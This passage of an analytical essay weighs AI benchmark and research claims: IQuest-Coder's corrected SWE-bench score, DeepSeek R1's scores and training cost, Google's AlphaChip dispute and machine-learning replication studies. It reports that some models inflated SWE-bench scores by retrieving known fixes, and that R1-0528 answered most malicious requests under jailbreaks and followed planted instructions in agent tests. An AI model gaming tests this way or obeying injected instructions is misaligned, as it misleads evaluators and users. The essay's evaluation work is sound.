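| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2 | 50.0 |
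| GPT-5.1 | 76.3 | 47.6 |
| IQuest-Coder, corrected score | 76.2 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.1 | 46.4 |

IQuest-Coder's first score on SWE-bench Verified put a small model from a new laboratory ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. The corrected score puts it about level with GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, given a standard error of about 1.9 points on 500 problems. That would still be impressive for a model of its size, but the corrected score is also IQuestLab's own figure. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, IQuest-Coder trails Sonnet 4.5 by 17 points and DeepSeek V3.2 by 13, so its strength on SWE-bench Verified doesn't extend to all programming work.

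Other figures in IQuestLab's documents also need careful reading. The technical report lists identical scores on three benchmarks for two versions of the model, Loop-Instruct and Loop-Thinking. This is probably a copying error, because their scores differ by 14 and 21 points on two other benchmarks. IQuestLab's download page for Loop-Instruct advertises 81.1% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, but Loop-Thinking earned that score, and Loop-Instruct scored 48.5%. The page describes the whole family of models, and a caption in the technical report identifies which version got the score, but someone who read only the download page could expect far too much from Loop-Instruct.

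The evidence about the SWE-bench score suggests an error rather than deceit. The benchmark's team had made the same mistake. Its members explained in a 2025 Hacker News discussion that they had believed their code hid future changes, found that it didn't, and patched it. A commenter in a later Hacker News thread pointed out that IQuestLab had also published detailed records of its model's runs. The company would have had good reason to keep those records private if it had known the model was copying answers.

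The model may have copied the answer in only a minority of its runs, so another commenter probably went too far in thinking the researchers would have caught the problem by looking at a single output. But a new laboratory whose small model has just beaten Claude Opus 4.5 should read enough of the records to find out why. The episode is evidence that IQuestLab tested carelessly, which is a reason to wait for outside results on its next model, but it is little evidence that the company is dishonest.

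Models from better-known developers exploit the same weakness. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests by Cursor, which makes programming software. When Cursor hid the later changes and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Both drops are much larger than IQuest-Coder's. An AI auditor judged that Opus had retrieved the known repair in 63% of its successful attempts.

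Restricting internet access may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation, so copied answers may not explain the whole drop. Cursor has a motive to criticize public benchmarks, because it competes with Anthropic and promotes its own private one. But it also reported the largest drop in the study for its own model, which makes the finding more believable. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, so a test environment that worked well enough for one model can inflate its successor's score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple defense, which is to delete the later history and block network access before each run.

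### DeepSeek R1 and its open weights

DeepSeek also belongs to a hedge fund, High-Flyer, based in Hangzhou. Liu (2025), in *What Is the DeepSeek Effect*, writes that few people had imagined advances in large AI models would come from China's quantitative funds. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, as a rival to o1, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model. The public barely knew the company, but its track record was better than its fame suggested, and specialists could already test its earlier models, including V3, released 25 days before R1.

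In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reported scores of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and 97.3% and 96.4% on a set of 500 competition problems. These leads are tiny. The examination has 30 questions, so 0.6 points is about a fifth of one question. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek reported that R1 was about 4 points behind o1, and Epoch AI's re-run matched DeepSeek's score for R1. The claim that R1 was roughly as good as o1 on tests like these was fair.

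DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With them, an outsider can run the same model under different settings, try it on private questions or look for memorized test answers. The developer can't replace the outsider's copy with a different model or see which questions the outsider asks. People can also repeat old tests years later, whereas a company might have withdrawn a hosted model by then.

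But running the weights correctly takes equipment and skill. IQuest-Coder's 40 billion parameters fill about 80 gigabytes at two bytes each, as much as a large data-center chip can hold. R1's 671 billion parameters fill about 670 gigabytes even at one byte each, so most people who test it rely on a hosting company. Epoch AI found that hosts tended to serve newer models worse than established ones. Some hosts' versions of one new model, GLM-4.6, scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond, while others scored below 40%. A low score in the first days after a launch can therefore be the host's fault, and a company with a bad model can use this as an excuse. The excuse is less convincing if several testers still get low scores after the developer has supplied working files and settings.

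DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data or its full training code, so outsiders had to rebuild the method from its description. The central step was reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems with checkable answers, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct ones. In January 2025, Hugging Face started Open R1, a project to reconstruct the missing parts. That same month, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used a similar method to teach a small model a number puzzle for about $30, and the model learned to check and revise its attempts. Such projects are evidence that the method works, at least on a small scale. They do not confirm R1's scores, but outsiders could test those directly with the weights.

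Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. Reviewers can demand clearer descriptions and more tests, and DeepSeek expanded its account of the training in response to its reviewers. But the reviewers did not retrain a model of R1's size. The eight months before publication, when anyone could download and test R1, were probably a more demanding check on its scores. Peer review was more useful for checking what the weights don't reveal, such as how DeepSeek prepared its data.

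### The training-cost figure

R1 became famous partly because it was said to be cheap, but people quoted figures that covered different things. DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model it built R1 from, reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. With the Nature paper, DeepSeek disclosed another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, for turning V3 into R1. Quoting $294,000 as the cost of building R1 leaves out about 95% of the computing.

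The total of about $5.9 million leaves out some of what DeepSeek spent on developing the model. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and neither figure is meant to cover salaries or the purchase of chips. DeepSeek stated the exclusion in the V3 paper, but people often quoted the V3 figure without mentioning it.

Outsiders can check whether the number of hours is plausible. Training a model takes roughly

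operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For V3, DeepSeek gave *N* as 37 billion and *D* as 14.8 trillion, so training needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for this stage gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is roughly a third of an H800's rated speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and large training runs often achieve about that much. DeepSeek did most of the work in a faster 8-bit format, which makes the rate easier still to reach.

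So the claim is believable, but the calculation doesn't verify it. Anyone can confirm *N* from the published weights, but *D* and the number of hours are DeepSeek's own figures. The calculation also doesn't show how many failed runs came before the successful one. If another company trained a similar model for $6 million, that would show the price was possible, but confirming what DeepSeek paid would require its computing logs and accounts.

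### The US government's evaluation

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, published an evaluation comparing R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

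This doesn't contradict what DeepSeek claimed in January. DeepSeek had compared R1 with o1, while the American models CAISI tested were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, which all came out after R1. R1 could have matched o1 in January and been well behind GPT-5 by September.

CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less to use, on average, than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. This weakens the general belief that DeepSeek's models are always cheaper, but it isn't evidence about the $5.6 million figure, which is a training cost.

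The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528, an updated version of R1, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on it were also 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. R1's mathematics and programming scores were not evidence of better security, because those benchmarks don't measure resistance to misuse.

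The Commerce Secretary introduced CAISI's evaluation as a comparison of American and "adversary AI," and said it proved that American AI dominates. That is a reason to examine which models and tests CAISI chose, but not to dismiss its results. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, other researchers can repeat the public benchmarks and the attacks on safeguards, but not the tests CAISI built privately, for which they have to rely on its reputation.

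### Whether to discount the name or the missing evidence

A reader who discounted all unknown companies' claims would have been right to doubt Reflection 70B but wrong to doubt R1's scores. For IQuest-Coder, subtracting 5 points from the original 81.4% would have been almost exactly right, but a reader who dismissed the model and assumed it scored 60% would have been further from the corrected figure than one who believed the original. Discounting unknown companies also doesn't protect readers from misleading claims by famous ones, such as Llama 4's leaderboard rank.

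A better rule is to discount a claim when the company withholds what others need to check it. This rule can treat two claims from the same company differently, which a rule based on the company's name can't do. DeepSeek supplied what people needed to test R1's scores but not its costs, so a reader following this rule would have trusted the scores more than the reported costs. IQuestLab released its model and the records of its runs. Its first score was wrong, but the error lasted only about three days.

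Reflection 70B is a harder case for this rule. Shumer offered the model for download, so he had met the rule on a literal reading by supplying the means of checking. But the files didn't reproduce his results, a private service was answering many users' prompts, and the test code and training data came out only a month later. Readers should therefore ask whether a company has released enough to reproduce the specific number it advertises. They often can't tell on the first day, because nobody has tried to reproduce it yet.

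Waiting solves most of this problem. If a company has released its model, testers are likely to report results within days, particularly when a startup claims to have beaten OpenAI. Few readers have to act before then, and those who do could reasonably give some weight to the company's earlier record. If the company has released nothing, waiting may produce no new evidence, and readers should discount its claims for longer.

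### Why notorious cases don't give a failure rate

Two of these three companies published scores that were too high, but that doesn't mean two-thirds of startups do. People remember Reflection 70B because it failed and R1 because it was unusually successful, while a startup that accurately reports an ordinary score gets little attention.

News coverage can make exaggeration look much more common than it is. Suppose that 200 startups announce scores in a year and ten of them exaggerate badly. Journalists cover eight of those ten and four of the 190 honest ones. Someone who follows the news sees exaggeration in eight of 12 stories, or 67%, when the true rate is 5%. These numbers are invented, but coverage inflates the apparent rate whenever journalists are more likely to report on exaggerated scores than on accurate ones.

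Estimating how often startups exaggerate their scores would require a list of every startup that announced one in a given period, including those nobody wrote about. Someone would then have to re-run all the models, or a random sample, and apply a definition of exaggeration chosen in advance. The definition matters because IQuest-Coder's 5-point error would count as exaggeration under a strict threshold but not a looser one.

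SPAR's comparison of 194 pairs of scores avoids the bias toward newsworthy failures, but it grouped developers by country, not by how well known they were. Grouping the same pairs by each developer's age or earlier record would be a useful start. That would still leave out startups whose models no outsider had tested, and the average for the rest could be misleading if testers tend to choose models whose scores look impressive or suspicious.

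## Google's chip-design paper in Nature

In June 2021, Google researchers reported in Nature that their software could lay out parts of a computer chip in under six hours, with results at least as good as human designers'. The claim came from a famous company and had passed peer review at a leading journal, but outsiders had neither the code nor the chip designs. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, have since tested the method on public designs, where an older technique usually matched or beat it with far less computation. However, Google has used the software's layouts in several generations of its own chips, and the designs behind the original claim are still secret.

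### How the software lays out a chip

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks and must arrange the parts of each. The largest parts, called macros, are mostly memory. The standard cells, which perform simple logic and can number in the millions, go around them. A good layout has short wires, low power use and signals that arrive on time. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) that evaluating one layout can take up to 72 hours and that human designers need months of attempts.

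Their software treats the task as a game. It puts the macros on a grid one at a time, and a simpler program then fits groups of standard cells around them. Only at the end does the software receive a reward:

reward = −wire length − λ × congestion − γ × density

The weights λ and γ set how much crowded wiring and crowded parts count against a layout. Google trained the software on these rewards by reinforcement learning, the method DeepSeek later used for R1. There are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to arrange 1,000 groups of parts on 1,000 grid cells, so learning from scratch is slow. Google pre-trained the software on up to 20 other blocks for 48 hours, then trained it further on each new block for up to six hours. The paper's figure of "under six hours" excludes the pre-training, which is reasonable for a company that reuses the pre-trained software many times, but someone with one block to place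 would need more than two days.

The main results cover five blocks from Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Lower is better on every measure in the table. The worst delay is how late the slowest signal arrives, and the total delay is the combined lateness of all the late signals.

| Block | Worst delay (ps), human | Worst delay (ps), Google | Total delay (ns), human | Total delay (ns), Google | Wire (m), human | Wire (m), Google |
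|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 84 | 47.6 | 23.3 | 51.12 | 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 | 59 | 98.1 | 170 | 62.92 | 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 | 11 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 20.74 | 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 | 52 | 17.9 | 0.7 | 29.16 | 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 | 68 | 97.2 | 141.0 | 37.99 | 36.59 |

Mirhoseini and colleagues called the layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics." That description is generous because, although the software beat the designers on worst delay every time, its total delay was higher on three blocks, including block 2, where it was 73% higher.

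Timing results also vary a great deal by chance. When the San Diego researchers later ran the software nine times on one public design, without pre-training, the total delay ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, so one result for each of five blocks is weak evidence about timing in either direction.

### What Nature's reviewers could check

Andrew Kahng, a chip-design specialist at UC San Diego, wrote a commentary on the paper in the same issue of Nature. According to Communications of the ACM, he said the results could "indeed seem magical" and expected the industry to try to replicate them. He had also reviewed the paper, according to a Register article quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Claims of Super-Human AI Chip Layout Back Under the Microscope*. Data Center Dynamics' *Google uses AI to speed up chip design* reported that a Nature editorial called the work an important achievement but said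 the expertise must be shared widely.

Markov (2024) reports in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that one reviewer requested results on public test designs, and that Nature accepted the paper on condition that Google release its code and data. Google released code in January 2022, seven months after publication, but supplied two functions only as compiled programs that outsiders couldn't read. It has never released the TPU blocks. Reviewers could judge whether the method was new and plausible, but without those blocks nobody outside Google could repeat the main result. Peer review was therefore a much weaker check on the numbers than Nature's prestige suggests.

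In February 2023, Kahng's group published its own test, in which Google's code did worse than human designers and older software. On September 20, Nature warned readers that the paper's performance claims "have been called into question," and a day later it retracted Kahng's commentary, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023).

Nature then had the paper reviewed again. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), an editor told the Google researchers in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting." That September, Nature removed its warning and published an addendum by the original authors. Google named the software AlphaChip and released a pre-trained version.

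The second review should count for more than the first, because Nature's editors knew the objections by then. But the authors quoted the editor's remark from a private message, and the addendum's new results came from another secret TPU block. In December 2025, a specialist journal of the engineering society IEEE accepted an expanded version of the San Diego study after two rounds of review. Peer reviewers have now approved papers on both sides, so knowing that a paper was peer-reviewed no longer helps a reader choose between them.

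### Whether the San Diego test was a fair replication

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared Google's code with human designers, a commercial program from Cadence, and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout. To avoid getting stuck, annealing accepts some changes that make the layout worse, but fewer as it proceeds.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the test hadn't used their method as published. It left out pre-training, which they compared to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. It also used less computing power, stopped training too early, and relied on chip technology much older than Google's. These differences were real, but in 2023 Google hadn't released its pre-trained model and had written in its instructions that training from scratch gave results comparable to the paper's or better. Goldie and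 colleagues point out that users could always do their own pre-training with the code.

In the expanded version, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, the San Diego group changed most of the settings that Google had criticized.

| Setting | Google's paper | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model |
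| Programs collecting practice layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics chips for training | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Rounds of training | Up to 6 hours | 200 | Up to 400 |
| Chip technology (nanometers) | 7 or smaller | 45 and 12 | 45, 12 and 7 |

The remaining shortfall in computing power probably matters little. Goldie and colleagues cite a chart in which more graphics chips gave better layouts, but the chart stops at eight, the number San Diego used. The best evidence that the replication was faithful comes from Ariane, the one design that Google has published in its own 7-nanometer technology. Google reported a cost of 0.787, where cost is the reward with its sign reversed. San Diego got a slightly better 0.761 with the pre-trained model. Annealing got 0.750, with 14% less wire, in 11 hours on ordinary processors, while AlphaChip took 55 hours and also needed graphics chips.

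Cheng and colleagues also tested three public designs in each of three technologies. Annealing had the lowest cost in six of the nine cases and used less wire than AlphaChip in seven. They write that AlphaChip had less total delay than annealing in six cases, but their results table seems to support at most five. Human designers did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases with the two larger designs. For one of these, AlphaChip needed about 24 times as much processor time as annealing.

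The expanded study tests the 2021 claim, not the best version of AlphaChip available today. Its main comparison leaves out DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google now recommends for arranging the standard cells. That is the right choice for judging the Nature paper, but an engineer deciding whether to use AlphaChip would want to see results for AlphaChip with DREAMPlace.

### Points that later evidence has settled

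The annealing program in Google's original comparison was too weak. A second group at Google had suspected this by 2022 and built a stronger one, and San Diego's independent versions confirm that good annealing can compete with AlphaChip on public designs. The claim that AlphaChip's layouts are superhuman doesn't hold for chips in general, since human designers beat it on most of the larger public designs. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (April 2026) still treats expert quality as a goal. It criticizes AlphaChip for needing too many practice layouts and proposes learning from human experts' layouts instead.

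Markov's accusation that Google withheld a critical detail has mostly failed. He wrote that Google's method began with the positions that commercial software had given to a chip's parts. Google did use those positions to group the standard cells. UC San Diego's 2023 study found that they improved wire length by up to 10%, which suggested that AlphaChip's results depended partly on the commercial software. But in the expanded study, removing them made almost no difference to the finished chip, and Goldie and colleagues got the same result on a TPU block. Google should have disclosed the step in 2021, but the step doesn't explain AlphaChip's performance.

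### Points still in dispute

Researchers still disagree about how much pre-training helps. In Google's tests on Ariane, a pre-trained model took six hours to get roughly the same result that one without pre-training reached in 48. The San Diego researchers found no such speedup on their versions of Ariane. Pre-training did let AlphaChip finish a design with 532 macros that it couldn't learn from scratch, though annealing still produced a better result. When Cheng and colleagues pre-trained a model themselves on more varied examples, training broke down. Google may know how to prevent this, but its published instructions weren't enough for an experienced outside group to do so.

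Goldie's and Cheng's groups also disagree about AlphaChip's reward, which doesn't measure timing. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 layouts by AlphaChip's cost and by the quality of the finished chip. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.09 for total delay. Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar analysis in the 2023 study because it covered only low-cost layouts from one design. That criticism is fair and applies to the newer analysis too, since a measure can separate good layouts from bad ones without being able to rank the good ones. But a designer choosing among AlphaChip's best layouts needs to rank the good ones. The same measure has become something of a public standard. In *How team Archgen Ranked First*, naveenvenkat describes winning a contest by testing every change against its public scorer.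 Anyone can check such a score, but it may still be a poor guide to the finished chip.

The second Google group's study is harder to assess. It found that annealing beat the software on 17 public designs, and it also covered 20 TPU blocks. Google refused to let the group publish after an internal committee concluded that the experiments didn't support the claims. Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee simple scripts that produced much better results for their method. Markov treats the study as independent confirmation of San Diego's. According to Goldie and colleagues, he helped write the study and works for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and his article disclosed neither fact. If so, he was partly confirming his own work. San Diego's results are better evidence because others can re-run the experiments, and outside researchers have already replicated the annealing results.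 Kahng has an interest too, since he helped create RePlAce, one of the programs Google said it had beaten. But he had publicly praised the Google paper, so he had some reason to hope it was right.

The dispute also includes an allegation of fraud. Google fired a researcher who had questioned the work, and he sued. According to a court document that Goldie and colleagues quote, he told a Google investigator that he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. The test results can't show whether there was fraud, because honest researchers can also choose weak comparisons and overstate their findings.

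### What only Google's data could settle

Nobody outside Google can check the five original results. Mirhoseini and colleagues didn't publish the number or sizes of the macros in each block, or say how experienced the human designers were or how long they worked. AlphaChip may be better on TPU blocks than on public designs, since it was trained on TPU blocks.

Markov suspects that some of the blocks used for pre-training closely resembled those used for testing. He cites a later Google study in which pre-training improved layouts only when the software had been pre-trained on earlier versions of the same design. That approach would be sensible for a company that revises its chips regularly, but its success would be much weaker support for the paper's claim that the software learns to handle chips it has never seen. Goldie and colleagues deny that any test data leaked into training, and neither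 side can prove its case without the blocks.

Google's best unpublished evidence is a blind trial from May 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If AlphaChip were only as good as its rivals, results at least this lopsided would occur about 5% of the time for the first program and 0.05% for the second. The trial's design is strong, partly because the engineers assessed the quality of finished layouts instead of the score AlphaChip is built to optimize. But license terms forbid Google to publish comparisons that name the programs, so readers can't examine the layouts or learn how Google chose the blocks. The trial is therefore considerable evidence for readers who trust Google, but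 little evidence for those who don't.

### What commercial use adds

Google reports that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of its TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of the next generation, Trillium, and seven blocks of its Axion processor. AlphaChip's wiring was 3.2% shorter than in human layouts on the v5e and 6.2% shorter on Trillium, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*.

Finished chips provide a kind of evidence that none of the benchmarks do. A layout in a finished chip has passed every later stage of design, and a bad one would have had serious consequences for the engineers who accepted it. Goldie and colleagues say that winning those engineers' trust took a long time, even after AlphaChip's scores were better than theirs. The growing number of blocks that AlphaChip has laid out suggests that the engineers were satisfied.

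It doesn't follow that AlphaChip is better than people. Suppose the two are equally good on average, and that the difference in wire length between their layouts varies from block to block with a standard deviation of 4%. If engineers always pick the layout with less wire, they will choose AlphaChip's for half the blocks, and those layouts will have on average 3.2% less wire than the human ones. These numbers are invented. Google hasn't explained how it chose the blocks or whether its averages include rejected layouts. Software like this would still be worth having, because engineers could use the better of two layouts for each block. But cheaper software might have offered the same benefit, and Google's use of AlphaChip doesn't rule that out.

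Markov offers a less flattering explanation. He says companies often use their own products even when they are inferior, and that Google could have tried AlphaChip on blocks that don't limit a chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, since Google cares far more about a multibillion-dollar chip project than about a research paper. They make a convincing case that Google wouldn't damage its chips to defend a publication, but they don't show that the chosen blocks were difficult or important.

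Use by another company would be better evidence, because that company has no paper to defend. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* quotes the chipmaker MediaTek as saying it had extended the technique and combined it with the industry's best practices. That suggests the idea is useful outside Google, but MediaTek's statement includes no measurements and concerns a modified version of the technique.

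Members of the AlphaChip team founded Ricursive Intelligence, which was valued at $4 billion after its first major funding round, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). Investors were betting on future products, so the valuation is very weak evidence of how well the method worked on five TPU blocks in 2021. But it gives the founders a larger financial stake in the Nature paper's reputation.

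## What happens when others re-run academic machine-learning papers

The AlphaChip dispute was about one method, but researchers have also tried to replicate published machine-learning papers in bulk, with success rates ranging from 8% to 86%. The rates differ so much mainly because the testers defined success differently and had different materials. In several recent studies, AI agents did the testing and caused many of the failures. A paper's results can also replicate perfectly while its conclusions about the method are wrong, if the baselines were weak or test data leaked into training.

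### Replication by hand

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to implement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code. A paper counted as reproduced if Raff's own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Some of the rules were loose. For example, a claim that a method was 700 times faster than an older one counted as confirmed if Raff's version was 300 times faster. Raff reproduced 162 of the papers, or 63.5%.

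Raff chose papers on topics of personal interest and had experience with similar methods, so that result isn't an estimate for the whole field. The study is more useful for comparing the successes with the failures. Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found no significant relationship between success and where a paper was published. The papers came from many venues, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but it gives little support to judging a paper by its venue. Success was much more common when the authors answered Raff's emails and when Raff needed fewer readings to implement the method. The second result is partly circular, since someone who can't get a method to work will keep rereading the paper.

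Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, started with the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. Unlike Raff, they used the original code if they could find it. They called a paper a full success if every experiment they finished gave the same result or supported the same conclusion, and a partial success if only some did.

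| What the authors shared | Papers tried | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced 86% of the papers with code and data, compared with 33% of those with only data. The samples are tiny, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from about 49% to 97% for the first group and from 15% to 58% for the second. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. A success could also cover only a small part of a paper. One of the six successes in the first group had ten experiments, and the team finished only one of them.

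The 86% is probably too high for papers in general. Gundersen and colleagues themselves cite three studies, not all of them about AI, in which outsiders running released code could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of the results they tried. Still, there is good reason to think that shared code helps. In Raff's study, which didn't use the authors' code, papers that had released code were not significantly easier to reproduce. If releasing code were mainly a sign of careful authors, those papers should have done better anyway, so it's more likely that code helps because people can run it.

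Authors now share much more than they used to. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, had a language model read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. Coakley and colleagues then used Gundersen's success rates to estimate how many papers an outsider could reproduce. For 2024, when another 27% of papers had open data but no code, the calculation is

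0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The same method gives 28% for 2014. The increase in sharing is well documented, but the estimated success rates depend entirely on 22 papers from 2016 or earlier. They also count any mention of released code as complete code. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that released code is complete. They used an AI program to inspect the code for a random sample of 100 empirical papers from NeurIPS, one of the five conferences. Authors had released code for 87 of the papers, but the program found code that produced every result it traced for only eight. The program may have missed some code, but when 11 researchers checked 120 of the problems the program reported, they judged only 1.7% to be incorrect.

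### Weak baselines

Most papers support a new method by comparing it with older ones, called baselines. The reported gain is the new method's score minus the best baseline's score. If researchers spend months adjusting the new method but run the baselines with poor settings, part of the gain comes from those poor settings. An outsider who re-runs the same comparison will get the same gain, because the baselines will still have the same settings.

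The best evidence on how often this happens comes from recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 papers from four conferences that proposed neural networks for this task. They could reproduce seven using the original code and at least one original dataset. They then compared those seven with simple, properly tuned baselines, which often beat six of them.

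One of the six was a network called CMN. The table shows how often each method's top five suggestions included an item the user had chosen but the researchers had held back.

| Method | CiteULike-a (%) | Pinterest (%) | Epinions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN (neural network) | 80.7 | 68.7 | 42.0 |
| Similar items | 81.2 | 69.7 | 38.2 |
| Random walk between users and items | 82.3 | 70.2 | 35.1 |
| The most popular items, for everyone | 18.0 | 16.7 | 54.3 |

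On the first two datasets, CMN performed about as well as much simpler methods, trailing them by only a point or two. It did much worse on the third, Epinions, where showing every user the same popular items beat it by 12 points. The paper that introduced CMN had not included that comparison.

The tests were reasonably fair to the neural networks, which ran with the settings their authors had reported as best for the same data. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger study by the same group and a fourth researcher, covered 26 papers and had similar results. Twelve of the papers had usable code and data. Simple methods beat eight of those 12 networks, and 11 lost once the comparison also included older machine-learning techniques. The remaining network was clearly better on only one dataset.

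These recommender-system papers had passed review at prestigious conferences. For the 12 with usable materials, the main problem was weak baselines rather than false scores, so a reader who checked only whether the scores replicated would have missed it. Google's chip-design paper had a similar problem, because the version of simulated annealing it used for comparison was too weak. But recommender systems are one small area, and the results don't show how common weak baselines are elsewhere.

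An average score can also exaggerate how much better one method is than another. If a model beats its rival by 20 points on one task and loses by one point on each of nine others, it leads by 1.1 points on average but is worse on nine of the ten tasks. In *Position*, Oh (2026) looked for weaknesses of this kind in ten public leaderboards by comparing up to 20 of the top models on each, two at a time. The tests asked whether the leader's advantage was more than trivial compared with the variation between tasks, whether it won more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it would keep its lead if a fifth of them were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one test. Failing one of three tests is a lenient standard for calling a lead fragile, but many papers claim in their abstracts to be state of the art, and readers usually take that to mean more than a slightly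 higher average.

### Data leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches a model during training, so the test no longer measures how well the model handles new cases. Contamination of language-model benchmarks is one form. In smaller studies, leakage often comes from how researchers divide their data.

For example, suppose a hospital has ten scans from each of 100 patients, and half of the patients have a disease. A researcher shuffles the 1,000 scans, trains a model on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. Almost every patient has scans in both groups, so the model can learn to recognize each patient's anatomy and recall that patient's diagnosis. It may score nearly 100% on the test without learning any sign of the disease, and then do no better than chance on new patients. To prevent this, the researcher should divide the patients instead of the scans, training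 on all the scans from 80 patients and testing on those from the other 20.

An outsider who runs the researcher's code will get nearly 100% too, because the code repeats the faulty division. Someone who rebuilds the study from its description might divide the data by patient, score about 50% and report a failed replication. Replication from the description alone can therefore find errors that running the original code can't, although it succeeds less often.

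To look for leakage, outsiders need to know how the authors divided the data. Four of the 22 papers that Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce didn't explain this, and the team could not reproduce any of those four. The team also cites Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) for the claim that reproducibility problems severely affect the sciences that use machine learning as a tool. Researchers in those fields may trust a model's predictions about patients or voters without being able to recognize a faulty test.

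### AI agents that re-run papers

People can replicate only a small fraction of what the field publishes. The five conferences in Coakley's study accepted about 12,000 papers in 2024. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an annual event for replication studies, accepted 16 papers for its session at NeurIPS this December. Several groups have therefore given the work to AI agents, which can install a paper's software, run its experiments and compare the results with the published ones.

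The least favorable results come from SAI, a company co-founded by a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. In July 2026 it published a review of all 168 papers that the machine-learning conference ICML had chosen for oral presentation, out of 23,918 submissions. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI completed re-runs of 105 papers. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in eight. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same two counts, but out of the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. Eight papers is less than 10% of either total.

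Some of these failures were tests that never finished. SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims in the typical paper. The figure rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI left out experiments that didn't run, stopped early or needed more hardware than SAI had. SAI estimated that a complete re-run would cost a median of $8,900 per paper, but more than $100,000 for 17 papers and nearly $2.2 million for one.

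Other failures were the authors' fault. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version the authors released trained 6.31%. Another reported scores from an AI judge, but the released code didn't include the judge. Four papers relied on models that providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly, however careful the authors were.

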